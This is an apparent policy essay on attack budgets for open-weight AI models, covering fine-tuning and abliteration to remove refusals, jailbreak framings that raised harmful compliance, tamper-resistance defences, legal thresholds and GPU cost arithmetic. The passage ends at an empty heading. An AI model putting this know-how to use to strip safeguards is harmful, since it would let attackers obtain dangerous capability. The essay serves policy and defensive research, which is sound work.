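# How much fine-tuning an open-weight model's safeguards should have to withstand at each capability tier

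## What an attack budget is and why it would rise with capability

An attack budget is the compute, data, skill and number of attempts that a rule-maker assumes an attacker has. The idea matters most for open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some proposals would let a developer release such a model only if its safeguards withstand every attack up to a stated budget, and would set a higher budget for more dangerous models.

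### Open weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned the accounts (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

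Nobody has that kind of control over an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a user can switch off any filter outside the model, and that a developer who discovers a hazard after release cannot recall the copies. The remaining protection is the safeguard, a property of the weights that keeps the model from giving dangerous help. It may be a trained tendency to refuse or a lack of knowledge, for instance because the developer removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data.

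Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples than the original training used. Each step shifts the weights slightly so that the model's answers move closer to the examples. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its own records. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same procedure to remove safeguards or add dangerous capabilities. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives this and other deliberate changes to the weights.

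*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer must choose a defence and publish the weights before the attacker chooses the data, the training objective and the number of updates. If 500 updates fail, the attacker can try 5,000, and the developer can't respond. The fifteen defences surveyed in the paper all assume a limited attacker. Some keep refusals stable under small changes to the weights, and others train the model against a short simulated attack, but nothing enforces the protection once an attacker goes further than the developer assumed.

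Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the work onerous. The requirement is written as a budget because developers could not honestly promise a tamper-proof model, but they can try to show that breaking the safeguard takes more resources than a given amount. The circumvention cost is the minimum resources an attacker needs to recover the dangerous capability.

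### Removing refusals and adding capability cost different amounts

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with OpenAI's open-weight models, distinguishes attackers who fine-tune a model to bypass its refusals from those who optimise it directly for harm.

Removing refusals is usually cheap, because the knowledge is already in the weights and the attacker only has to change whether the model shares it. Anthropic researchers did this to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, using "abliteration", a modification of the weights that weakens refusal. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, the work took about 2,200 GPU-hours and $4,400. The altered model refused only about 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests in three standard safety test sets, while its score on a science evaluation matched the original's and some of its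 cyber scores fell by only a few percent. An attacker could often avoid even that expense, because the unaltered model took part in harmful tasks 64% of the time when the prompt described a fictional security exercise, and 92% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening of its reasoning.

If a model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants it to have, the attacker has to find or write technical data and have enough expertise to tell good answers from bad ones. Casper and colleagues think current evidence suggests that filtering whole scientific domains out of the training data gives fairly durable safeguards, whereas filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. The evidence is mixed, since one implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. Still, when OpenAI used its own training tools to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for harm, the model stayed below the company's threshold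 for High capability in both biology and cyberattack.

A tester who tries only to strip refusals from a model that lacks dangerous knowledge will find little dangerous capability, and may wrongly conclude that the model is hard to make dangerous. The required budget therefore has to cover both removing refusals and teaching the missing knowledge. It should also cover changes to the weights other than ordinary training, such as abliteration.

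### The rule

Write $\theta$ for the released weights, $a$ for an attack, $c(a)$ for its cost and $a(\theta)$ for the model that results. Let $D$ be a measure of dangerous capability, such as a score on tests of how far a model helps with a particular harm, and let $\tau_k$ be the score at which capability tier $k$ begins. The required budget for that tier is $B_k$, and the rule is:

$$D(a(\theta)) < \tau_k \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ with } c(a) \le B_k$$

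The circumvention cost for the tier is the price of the cheapest attack that succeeds:

$$C_k(\theta) = \min\{\,c(a) : D(a(\theta)) \ge \tau_k\,\}$$

The rule then requires $C_k(\theta)$ to exceed $B_k$. Doing nothing counts as a zero-cost attack, so a model that gives tier-$k$ help straight after download fails.

The condition applies separately at each tier. Suppose, with invented figures, that the budget is $100,000 for the lower of two tiers and $10 million for the higher. A model that an attacker can bring to the lower tier for $5,000 fails. A model that costs $1 million to bring to the lower tier and $5 million to bring to the higher one passes the lower test but fails the higher. The rule depends on what an attacker can turn a model into rather than how the model behaves at release, so it avoids a circular argument about which tier a filtered model belongs in.

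$D$ has to measure help that somebody could use. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model both complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, since some defences work by destroying that ability when anyone trains the model for harm. Also, no test can cover "every attack". A successful attack proves that the circumvention cost is at most what the tester spent, but a failed one proves only that this attack failed.

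### What the tiers look like in practice

A capability tier is a level of dangerous capability, defined by what harm the model could help with and whom it could help. Tiers are based on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from using the model.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two tiers of capability. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the full definitions and defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI repeated the Critical definition for cyberattack in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The wording may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging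 Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that a rewrite was under way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the threshold for non-novel weapons, and CB-2 is the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 on May 26 "to better track the threat model of concern".

| Tier | Whom the model helps | What becomes possible |
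|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats, through "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody at all if the model works alone with tools | Developing "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat |
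| OpenAI High, cyber | People whose operations human bottlenecks now limit | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Anyone able to state a goal | "Functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws still unknown to defenders) in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or novel attack strategies from start to finish |
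| Anthropic CB-1 | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing and deploying a novel weapon, with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |

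### Why raise the budget with the tier

The main argument for raising the attack budget with capability is that a much worse harm justifies a much more burdensome safeguard, because a safeguard is worthwhile when it prevents more expected harm than it causes. OpenAI associates High capability in biology with more frequent attacks using known agents, and Critical capability with possible deaths in the millions.

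Those drawbacks are real, so developers of weak models should not have to accept them. Casper and colleagues describe a data filter that used less than 1% of the model's training compute but threw out many harmless documents. Developers may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity. Defenders also use models that do not refuse. CBS News reports that after OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because closed ones blocked the work. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

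Attackers also tend to be richer at the higher tiers. The CB-2 threshold describes a team with millions of dollars, and a safeguard that costs $50,000 to break would hardly delay it, so Anthropic recommends a higher standard of protection at CB-2, one that would hold against "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors". The CB-1 budget should still be higher than what a novice can afford, because somebody more capable can remove the model's safeguards once and post the result for novices to use. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards already exist.

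The simplest case against a schedule is that a flat rule is easier to check. With one budget for all models, nobody has to argue over a model's tier, and those arguments can be slow. OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its closed model Astra, and it reached a firm judgement only on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. Tiers are even harder to settle in biology. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding that this model falls short of CB-2, points out how much the finding depends on human-intensive evaluations. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that measurement gaps tilt such decisions towards "not crossed". A schedule would give developers another reason to lean that way, because a lower tier means a smaller budget.

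This objection is reasonable, but a flat rule saves less work than it seems to, because somebody still has to do the difficult part, which is measuring dangerous capability after each attack and comparing it with a threshold. A single budget large enough to deter a CB-2 team would also probably keep many fairly harmless models off the market, while one small enough for those models would do little against the team. A schedule that rises with capability seems better, provided that doubtful cases go into the higher tier.

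### Which tier the strongest open-weight models reach

Open-weight models improved quickly at cyberattacks over the summer of 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented joint British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

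NIST, the US standards institute, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. When Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic restricts access, succeeded in 56, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. With researchers guiding it, GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and chained them into an attack that could read any file on a victim's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit after 20 minutes of human attention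 and $20.40 of computing.

These reports compare GLM-5.3 with other models but don't assign it a tier, so any placement is an inference. It probably meets OpenAI's High threshold for cyber, since it can automate much of finding and exploiting flaws that matter. OpenAI had rated its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and a four-month lag plausibly leaves GLM-5.3 in the same range. It does not appear to reach Critical yet. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it, so if the High placement is right, the model would fail the rule in cyber even with an attack budget of zero.

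Much less is public about biology. OpenAI found in August 2025 that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High, but stronger open-weight models have appeared since. Among closed models, according to gentic.news, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 meets CB-1 but not CB-2. An open-weight model a few months behind might well meet CB-1 too, but the published tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 described here cover cyberattacks, and skill in one field is poor evidence of skill in the other. A regulator would have to commission tests or assume the higher tier.

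### The choices, in order

Anyone who writes such a rule has to settle the following, and each answer limits the ones after it.

1. Which harms the rule covers, where each tier begins, and who decides doubtful cases.
2. What units the budget uses. A sum of money is easy to compare across attacks, but it can hide differences in data, skill and number of attempts.
3. What to peg the budget to. One candidate is the from-scratch cost, which is what the attacker would pay to train an equally capable model without safeguards. Another is the substitute cost, the least it would take to get the same dangerous help by adapting another available model. The substitute cost fits a rule about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible.
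4. Which attackers the budget should price out, and which it will knowingly leave to other defences.
5. The figure for each tier, and how to revise it as computing gets cheaper and attack methods improve.
6. What evidence shows that a safeguard meets its budget, who gathers it, and how hard they must try to break the model before the developer may release it.

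## Budgets already written into laws, company policies and tests

Legislators, regulators and AI companies have already set figures for how much fine-tuning is enough to matter. They chose most of these figures to decide who is responsible for a modified model or when a developer must take extra precautions, so anyone using one as a required budget would first need to check its original purpose. A few other figures describe the attackers that researchers simulated in tests.

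### California's SB 1047

The best-known figures are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It imposed duties on developers of "covered models", those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic) at a cost above $100 million.

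The bill used the amount of fine-tuning to decide whether the original developer or the modifier was responsible for the resulting model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Smaller jobs were supposed to produce a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible. A modifier had to meet both thresholds before responsibility moved, although people often shorten the rule to "$3 \times 10^{25}$ operations or $10 million".

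The compute figure corresponds to more spending than the dollar figure. The GLM-5.3 work described earlier cost about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, and assuming each GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, $10 million buys roughly $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations cost about $42 million. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for a model that somebody else had spent $20 million fine-tuning.

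Although the developer was answerable, its safeguards did not have to survive that much fine-tuning. It had to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards, and could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. It also had to describe how it tested for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A developer whose safeguards were defeated by a $5,000 attack would not automatically have broken the law, but would have had to argue that the remaining risk was reasonable.

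The compute figure came first, and legislative staff doubted it early on. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, pointed out that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much compute as the original training, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." For comparison, it cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications saying that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments. It also cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training text.

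That comparison seems fair for refusals, but it overstates the problem for a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. The committee responded by letting a state body revise the compute thresholds from 2027, as evidence accumulated about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. The final bill kept that idea and gave California's Government Operations Agency the job of updating the thresholds every year.

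The $10 million figure was added in August for a different purpose. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it would protect the open-source ecosystem, because anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations under the bill. There is no sign that anybody derived the figure from what an attacker might spend. The bill adjusted it for inflation, but no agency could change it.

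The same amendments clarified that a person became a developer only by doing the full amount of fine-tuning alone. This rule is fair to someone who downloads a model that others have already modified, but it would be a poor way to count an attack budget, because an attacker benefits from all the earlier fine-tuning, no matter who paid for it.

The final wording also has a flaw that anyone reusing it should fix. A derivative includes a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a $4,000 run that removes every refusal produces neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The cost phrase could instead describe the threshold rather than the run. That reading covers cheap fine-tuning and fits the bill's purpose much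 better. Abliteration would probably have counted on either reading, because the bill included copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" regardless of cost.

Neither figure varied with capability. The compute figure was fixed, so it was a smaller share of training compute for larger models. It was 30% for the smallest covered model, but would be 3% for a model trained with $10^{27}$ operations.

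One part of the bill did consider what an attacker could have done without the model. Under the August amendments, Calvin wrote, a developer would be liable only if its model "materially enabled" the malicious actor. If the actor could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not be responsible. This is a comparison with the cost of building a model from scratch, but a court would have made it after the harm, rather than a tester before release.

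### Anthropic's 1% clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of replicating itself autonomously. The policy counted both what the model could already do and what it could do after further improvements "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost", such as fine-tuning, better prompts, and added tools or supporting software.

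The clause triggers precautions, and Anthropic wrote it for a closed model that somebody might steal and then fine-tune. It did not require safeguards to withstand fine-tuning within the 1%. Anthropic thought that trained refusals could "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" within that amount, so it treated them as irrelevant to a model's level, which was supposed to reflect the model's underlying knowledge and capabilities.

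Even so, the clause has almost the same form as the rule in the previous section. If $T$ is the total training cost and $C_k(\theta)$ is the circumvention cost for the tier, a model was ASL-3 when

$$C_k(\theta) < 0.01\,T$$

The consequences were also similar. Before Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model, world-class experts had to attack it and find no practically important catastrophic misuse. If the deployment included releasing the weights, the experts had to be able to use the weights in their attacks, and Anthropic warned that the test might then be "difficult or impossible" to pass. Together, these rules would have made it very hard to release the weights of any model that could be made dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost.

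A required budget of 1% of training cost would be $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. This budget would depend on the developer's spending rather than the model's danger, so if two models were equally dangerous, the one that cost less to train could have weaker safeguards. The definition does not show how the 1% figure was derived, and it covers only one level. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

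The October 2024 version of the policy described the attacker in words. It required Anthropic's researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to assume that theft was possible, test versions without safety training, and at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to allow for improvements that "a moderately resourced group" could make in the following months, but not for techniques that needed large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information.

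This describes an attacker better than a percentage does, because it covers skill and access as well as money, but it is harder to check. An outsider with Anthropic's financial accounts could have worked out whether a test used 1% of the training cost, but two careful people could disagree about what a moderately resourced group can do.

On theft, the 2024 policy was more specific about which attackers had to be stopped. ASL-3 security had to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, among others. It did not have to stop state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level backing. The higher standard that Anthropic now recommends at CB-2 is similar. These standards rise with capability, but they specify types of attacker without setting the size of the attack to be withstood.

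### The European one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was made. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount instead. That amount is $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

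For the smallest model that SB 1047 would have covered, the European and Californian lines nearly coincide, at $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. They separate for larger models:

| Compute used to train the original model | SB 1047 | One-third guideline | 1% clause, if cost tracks compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ operations | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{24}$ |
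| $10^{27}$ operations | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ |

The guideline is useful for dividing paperwork among companies that intend to comply. A modification that uses a third of the original compute plausibly produces a different model, and whoever made it knows more about that model than the first developer does. But the guideline doesn't indicate how much compute a criminal would use. At the GPU speed assumed above, the 2,200 GPU-hours of work on GLM-5.3 come to about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of even the fallback threshold for models with systemic risk.

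The guideline's one-third threshold determines when someone who modifies a model takes on duties. It doesn't require the original provider to build safeguards that withstand that much fine-tuning, and a regulator who made it a required budget would be demanding far more than any safeguard described here can withstand. Like the 1% clause, the threshold rises with the size of the original model, regardless of what the model can do.

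### Rules that match the test to the attacker

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with attackers more directly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe it in *Beyond the Binary* as a voluntary guideline that helps developers comply with the AI Act. They add that the Code emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models afterward.

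Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to make their safeguards robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release the model. When they test for dangerous capabilities, they must work at least as hard to draw them out as the relevant misusers could. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, AI 800-1, also ties testing to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. Neither document specifies an amount of money, compute or time.

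Unlike a fixed figure, this approach lets the budget rise with the tier without anybody having to write a schedule, and keep up as attackers get better tools. When the feared scenario is a novice with a known pathogen, the tester imitates a novice with whatever help novices can get, but imitating a well-funded team designing a new pathogen takes more money and better biologists.

The weakness is that the developer usually chooses the scenario. One company might assume an attacker with $10,000 and a weekend, while another assumes one with $1 million and six months, and both could say they had matched the attacker. A developer that wants to release its weights has a reason to assume the weaker attacker. A regulator could keep the principle of matching the attacker but remove much of that freedom by publishing the attacker's resources for each tier.

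### Attackers in tests and in researchers' suggestions

Researchers who test tamper resistance have to choose how much fine-tuning to apply, because they must stop training at some point. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure compute budget when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses, but academic tests are usually much smaller.

The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* compares several safeguards against biological misuse by how many fine-tuning steps they withstand. Refusal training fails within a few steps. TAR, a method that trains a model to resist being fine-tuned back to dangerous behaviour, lasted for hundreds of steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. Deep Ignorance, a 2025 project that filtered dangerous material out of the training data, produced models of about 7 billion parameters that resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.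 The essay puts the cost of that fine-tuning at about $200.

These figures show how far the experimenters went. They are not estimates of what an attacker would spend, and nobody chose them to suit a capability tier. A larger model that survived the same 10,000 steps would have survived a more expensive attack, because the price depends on model size. The essay acknowledges that the benchmarks used to detect recovered knowledge are only a proxy for the ability to do harm.

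The essay also considers its own target of keeping the circumvention cost above $10,000 for three years while defenders prepare other measures. Because computing and training methods get cheaper, it estimates that a safeguard might have to cost around $700,000 to break today. The $10,000 figure is an illustration and isn't tied to any capability tier.

The most direct attempt to match budgets to attackers comes from an informal online exchange between researchers. One objected that a published defence had been tested against only a single pass over 10,000 training examples, which is tiny compared with the original training. The researcher suggested a budget of at least $1 million, and perhaps much more, if the concern is that the open-source community will unlock a model that refuses harmful requests. For China or a large terrorist group, the reply proposed a budget closer to 1–10% of the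 cost of training a model from scratch, though the researcher had thought about defending against such attackers and saw no promising way to do it.

A co-author of the defence agreed that the tested attacks were very small, and that nobody had worked out how a defence's strength relates to the budget needed to overcome it. The co-author also conceded that the defence would not affect a group able to train its own model, but thought stopping everyone with less money was still worthwhile. If governments could one day detect large training runs, a defence that forced attackers to spend almost as much as a new model costs would be valuable even against rich groups, because it would push them towards a run large enough to detect.

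The $1 million figure for hobbyists seems high but makes sense if many people can contribute and all of them can use the result. The range for states depends heavily on what the model cost to train. It is $10 million to $100 million for a $1 billion model, but $100,000 to $1 million for a $10 million model, which is no more than the hobbyists' budget. A rule that used both figures would therefore need a minimum budget for states. Both figures are expert judgements, and neither researcher offered a calculation.

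### Proposals for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers release models in tiers, making each model only as open as its demonstrated safety justifies. Most models would stay freely downloadable. Developers would offer riskier ones only to vetted researchers, or let people use them in a controlled environment without handing over the weights. They would not release a model at all if no form of release were safe.

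They want release decisions to rest on "concrete, testable safety criteria", and they ask government AI safety institutes to develop the risk thresholds and test methods. They mention TAR and the deliberate removal of dangerous knowledge as promising but early defences. Their tiers describe who gets access, but none specifies how large an attack a safeguard should survive.

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), which introduces the policy framework published at uncensorable.ai, starts from the fact that the best open-weight models are Chinese. It sets out four classes of action the US government could take over biological risk. Most would apply only if the government concluded, for example after standardised tests of dangerous capabilities, that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk. The author hopes that safeguards will become "robust enough that none of this needs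 to be implemented". The introduction does not set a required fine-tuning budget, which would give "robust enough" a definite meaning.

The two proposals would also use a budget differently. Under Özcan and colleagues' proposal, it could determine whether a developer may publish a given model. The American framework covers models that foreign companies have already published, so the government could only treat a failed test as a sign that it needed to act in some other way.

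### What each figure does

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it does | Does it rise with dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and $10 million | California Legislature, SB 1047 | Allocates liability between the original developer and the modifier | No |
| One third of the original compute | European Commission guidelines | Triggers a provider's duties for the modifier | No, only with the original model's compute |
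| Less than 1% of total training cost | Anthropic, 2023 policy | Triggers ASL-3 precautions | No, it applies to one level and grows with training cost |
| A seven-figure sum | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | Describes a tested attacker | No |
| 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, about $200 | Deep Ignorance, priced in *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* | Describes a tested attacker | No |
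| $10,000 for three years | *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* | Illustrates a target | No |
| At least $1 million, or 1–10% of from-scratch cost | Informal exchange between researchers | Suggests an attacker to defend against | Only indirectly, through the kind of attacker |

None of these states, for every capability tier, the fine-tuning budget a safeguard must withstand before release, and no 2026 proposal appears to do so either. Anthropic's current policy comes closest on tiers, because it calls for stronger protection at CB-2 than at CB-1, but it does not specify how much an attacker at either tier would spend on fine-tuning. The researchers' exchange gives amounts but does not assign them to tiers.

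The existing figures also differ too much for a regulator to settle on a value between them. For a model that cost $100 million to train with $10^{26}$ operations, the 1% clause gives $1 million. The European threshold, at the prices assumed above, comes to about $46 million in GPU rental, nearly half the model's training cost. The Deep Ignorance test stopped at $200. The figures differ because they were meant for different purposes, and only the $200 figure describes an attack that a safeguard has survived.

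## Stating the budget in compute, data, skill and attempts

Laws measure fine-tuning in operations, companies in dollars or percentages, and researchers usually in training steps. A required budget needs units that describe the same amount of work no matter which model the attacker starts from.

### Why training steps are a poor unit

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights once using a batch of examples, so the compute it takes depends on the number of examples, their length, and the size of the model. The Deep Ignorance test used 300 million tokens in 10,000 steps, or 30,000 tokens a step. An experimenter who put a single 200-token example in each batch could report the same number of steps after using only 2 million tokens and about 1/150 of the compute.

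Two attacks with the same number of steps can also change a model by very different amounts, because the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a public toolkit for attacking the safeguards of open-weight models, lets the learning rate vary a thousandfold, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$.

Attackers have no reason to keep any of these settings fixed. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours to fine-tune small models without human help. One agent began with 203,178 examples in batches of four and ran out of time, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed for the same data, so under a limit stated in steps, the larger batches would have counted as a weaker attack.

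Casper and colleagues list tokens, compute and effort as competing measures of the budget, and say that the lack of an agreed measure is one of the obstacles to comparing tests. Tokens are a better measure than steps because the amount of data in a step depends on the batch size, but each token takes more compute to process on a larger model. Compute accounts for both the number of tokens and the size of the model.

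### From tokens to dollars

Training on $D$ tokens takes roughly

$$F \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that take part in processing each token. Running the model forwards takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out the adjustments takes about four more operations. LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, skips part of the second stage and needs closer to $4ND$.

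The number of GPU-hours is then

$$H = \frac{6ND}{3600\,s\,u}$$

where $s$ is the GPU's peak speed in operations per second and $u$ is its utilisation, the share of that peak the training achieves. An Nvidia H100, a common GPU for this work, has a peak of about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ in the 16-bit arithmetic that most training uses, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for well-written code.

For 300 million tokens and a model with 6.9 billion parameters, all of them active, the formula gives about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which would take one H100 about 8.7 hours. Rank and colleagues assumed a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour in March 2026, so the run would cost $22 to $26. The cloud company Nebius charges more, at $4.50 an hour from October 1, up from $3.85, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing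 2026* (2026) lists H100s from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies.

The table applies these prices to the same 300 million tokens, for the small model and for a much larger one with 32 billion active parameters.

| H100 price per hour | 6.9 billion parameters, 8.7 GPU-hours | 32 billion active parameters, 40 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38, lowest listed | $12 | $56 |
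| $3.00, upper assumption of Rank and colleagues | $26 | $121 |
| $4.50, Nebius | $39 | $182 |
| $12.29, highest listed | $107 | $497 |

Casper and colleagues wrote that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only "tens of dollars", which agrees with the calculation, and that they may take only minutes. A run of this size could finish that quickly if the attacker divided it among enough machines. Elapsed time is also a bad measure of cost, since 64 GPUs working perfectly together would finish in about eight minutes but use the same number of GPU-hours.

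The other published estimate for the 300-million-token run, about $200, came without a calculation, but ordinary inefficiency could account for the gap. Full fine-tuning with the usual software needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 110 gigabytes for this model. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so one isn't enough unless the attacker uses a memory-saving method. Google Cloud rents out eight H100s together for $88.49 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs. The run would cost $96 on that machine at 40% utilisation and $193 at 20%. A few failed starts could have a similar effect on cheaper hardware. The gap hardly matters for policy, because either sum is less than the price of a cheap laptop.

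### What the formula leaves out for large models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The formula counts only the active parameters, so even a huge model looks cheap to fine-tune. With 32 billion active parameters, the example takes $5.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations and costs $121 at $3 an hour.

Hardly anyone could do it for that price, because the attacker has to keep every expert in memory, including those a given token doesn't use. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a model with a trillion total parameters would need 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 H100s. The computation would take only 12 minutes on those GPUs, but an attacker who first spends ten hours getting the training program to work across all 200 will have paid $6,000 in rent before the run begins.

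Kimi K3 is larger still. Forkast reports 2.8 trillion parameters and a download of about 1.56 terabytes, so twenty H100s would barely hold even the compressed weights.

LoRA reduces the memory needed. If the attacker compresses a trillion parameters to four bits each, they take up half a terabyte and fit on a single machine with eight H100s, with little room to spare. The engineering is still awkward, because somebody has to split the model across GPUs, keep training from overloading a few of the experts, and recover when hardware fails. Anthropic's researchers used 2,200 GPU-hours to weaken the refusals of GLM-5.3, 55 times the 40 in the example, although abliteration needs little or no training. The comparison is loose, since GLM-5.3 may differ in size from the example and the researchers' total may include a lot of testing. It still suggests that training arithmetic accounts for a small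 part of the GPU-hours needed to modify a large model. A budget for such models should count all the GPU-hours the attacker rents, including idle ones.

### Whether dangerous training data is scarce

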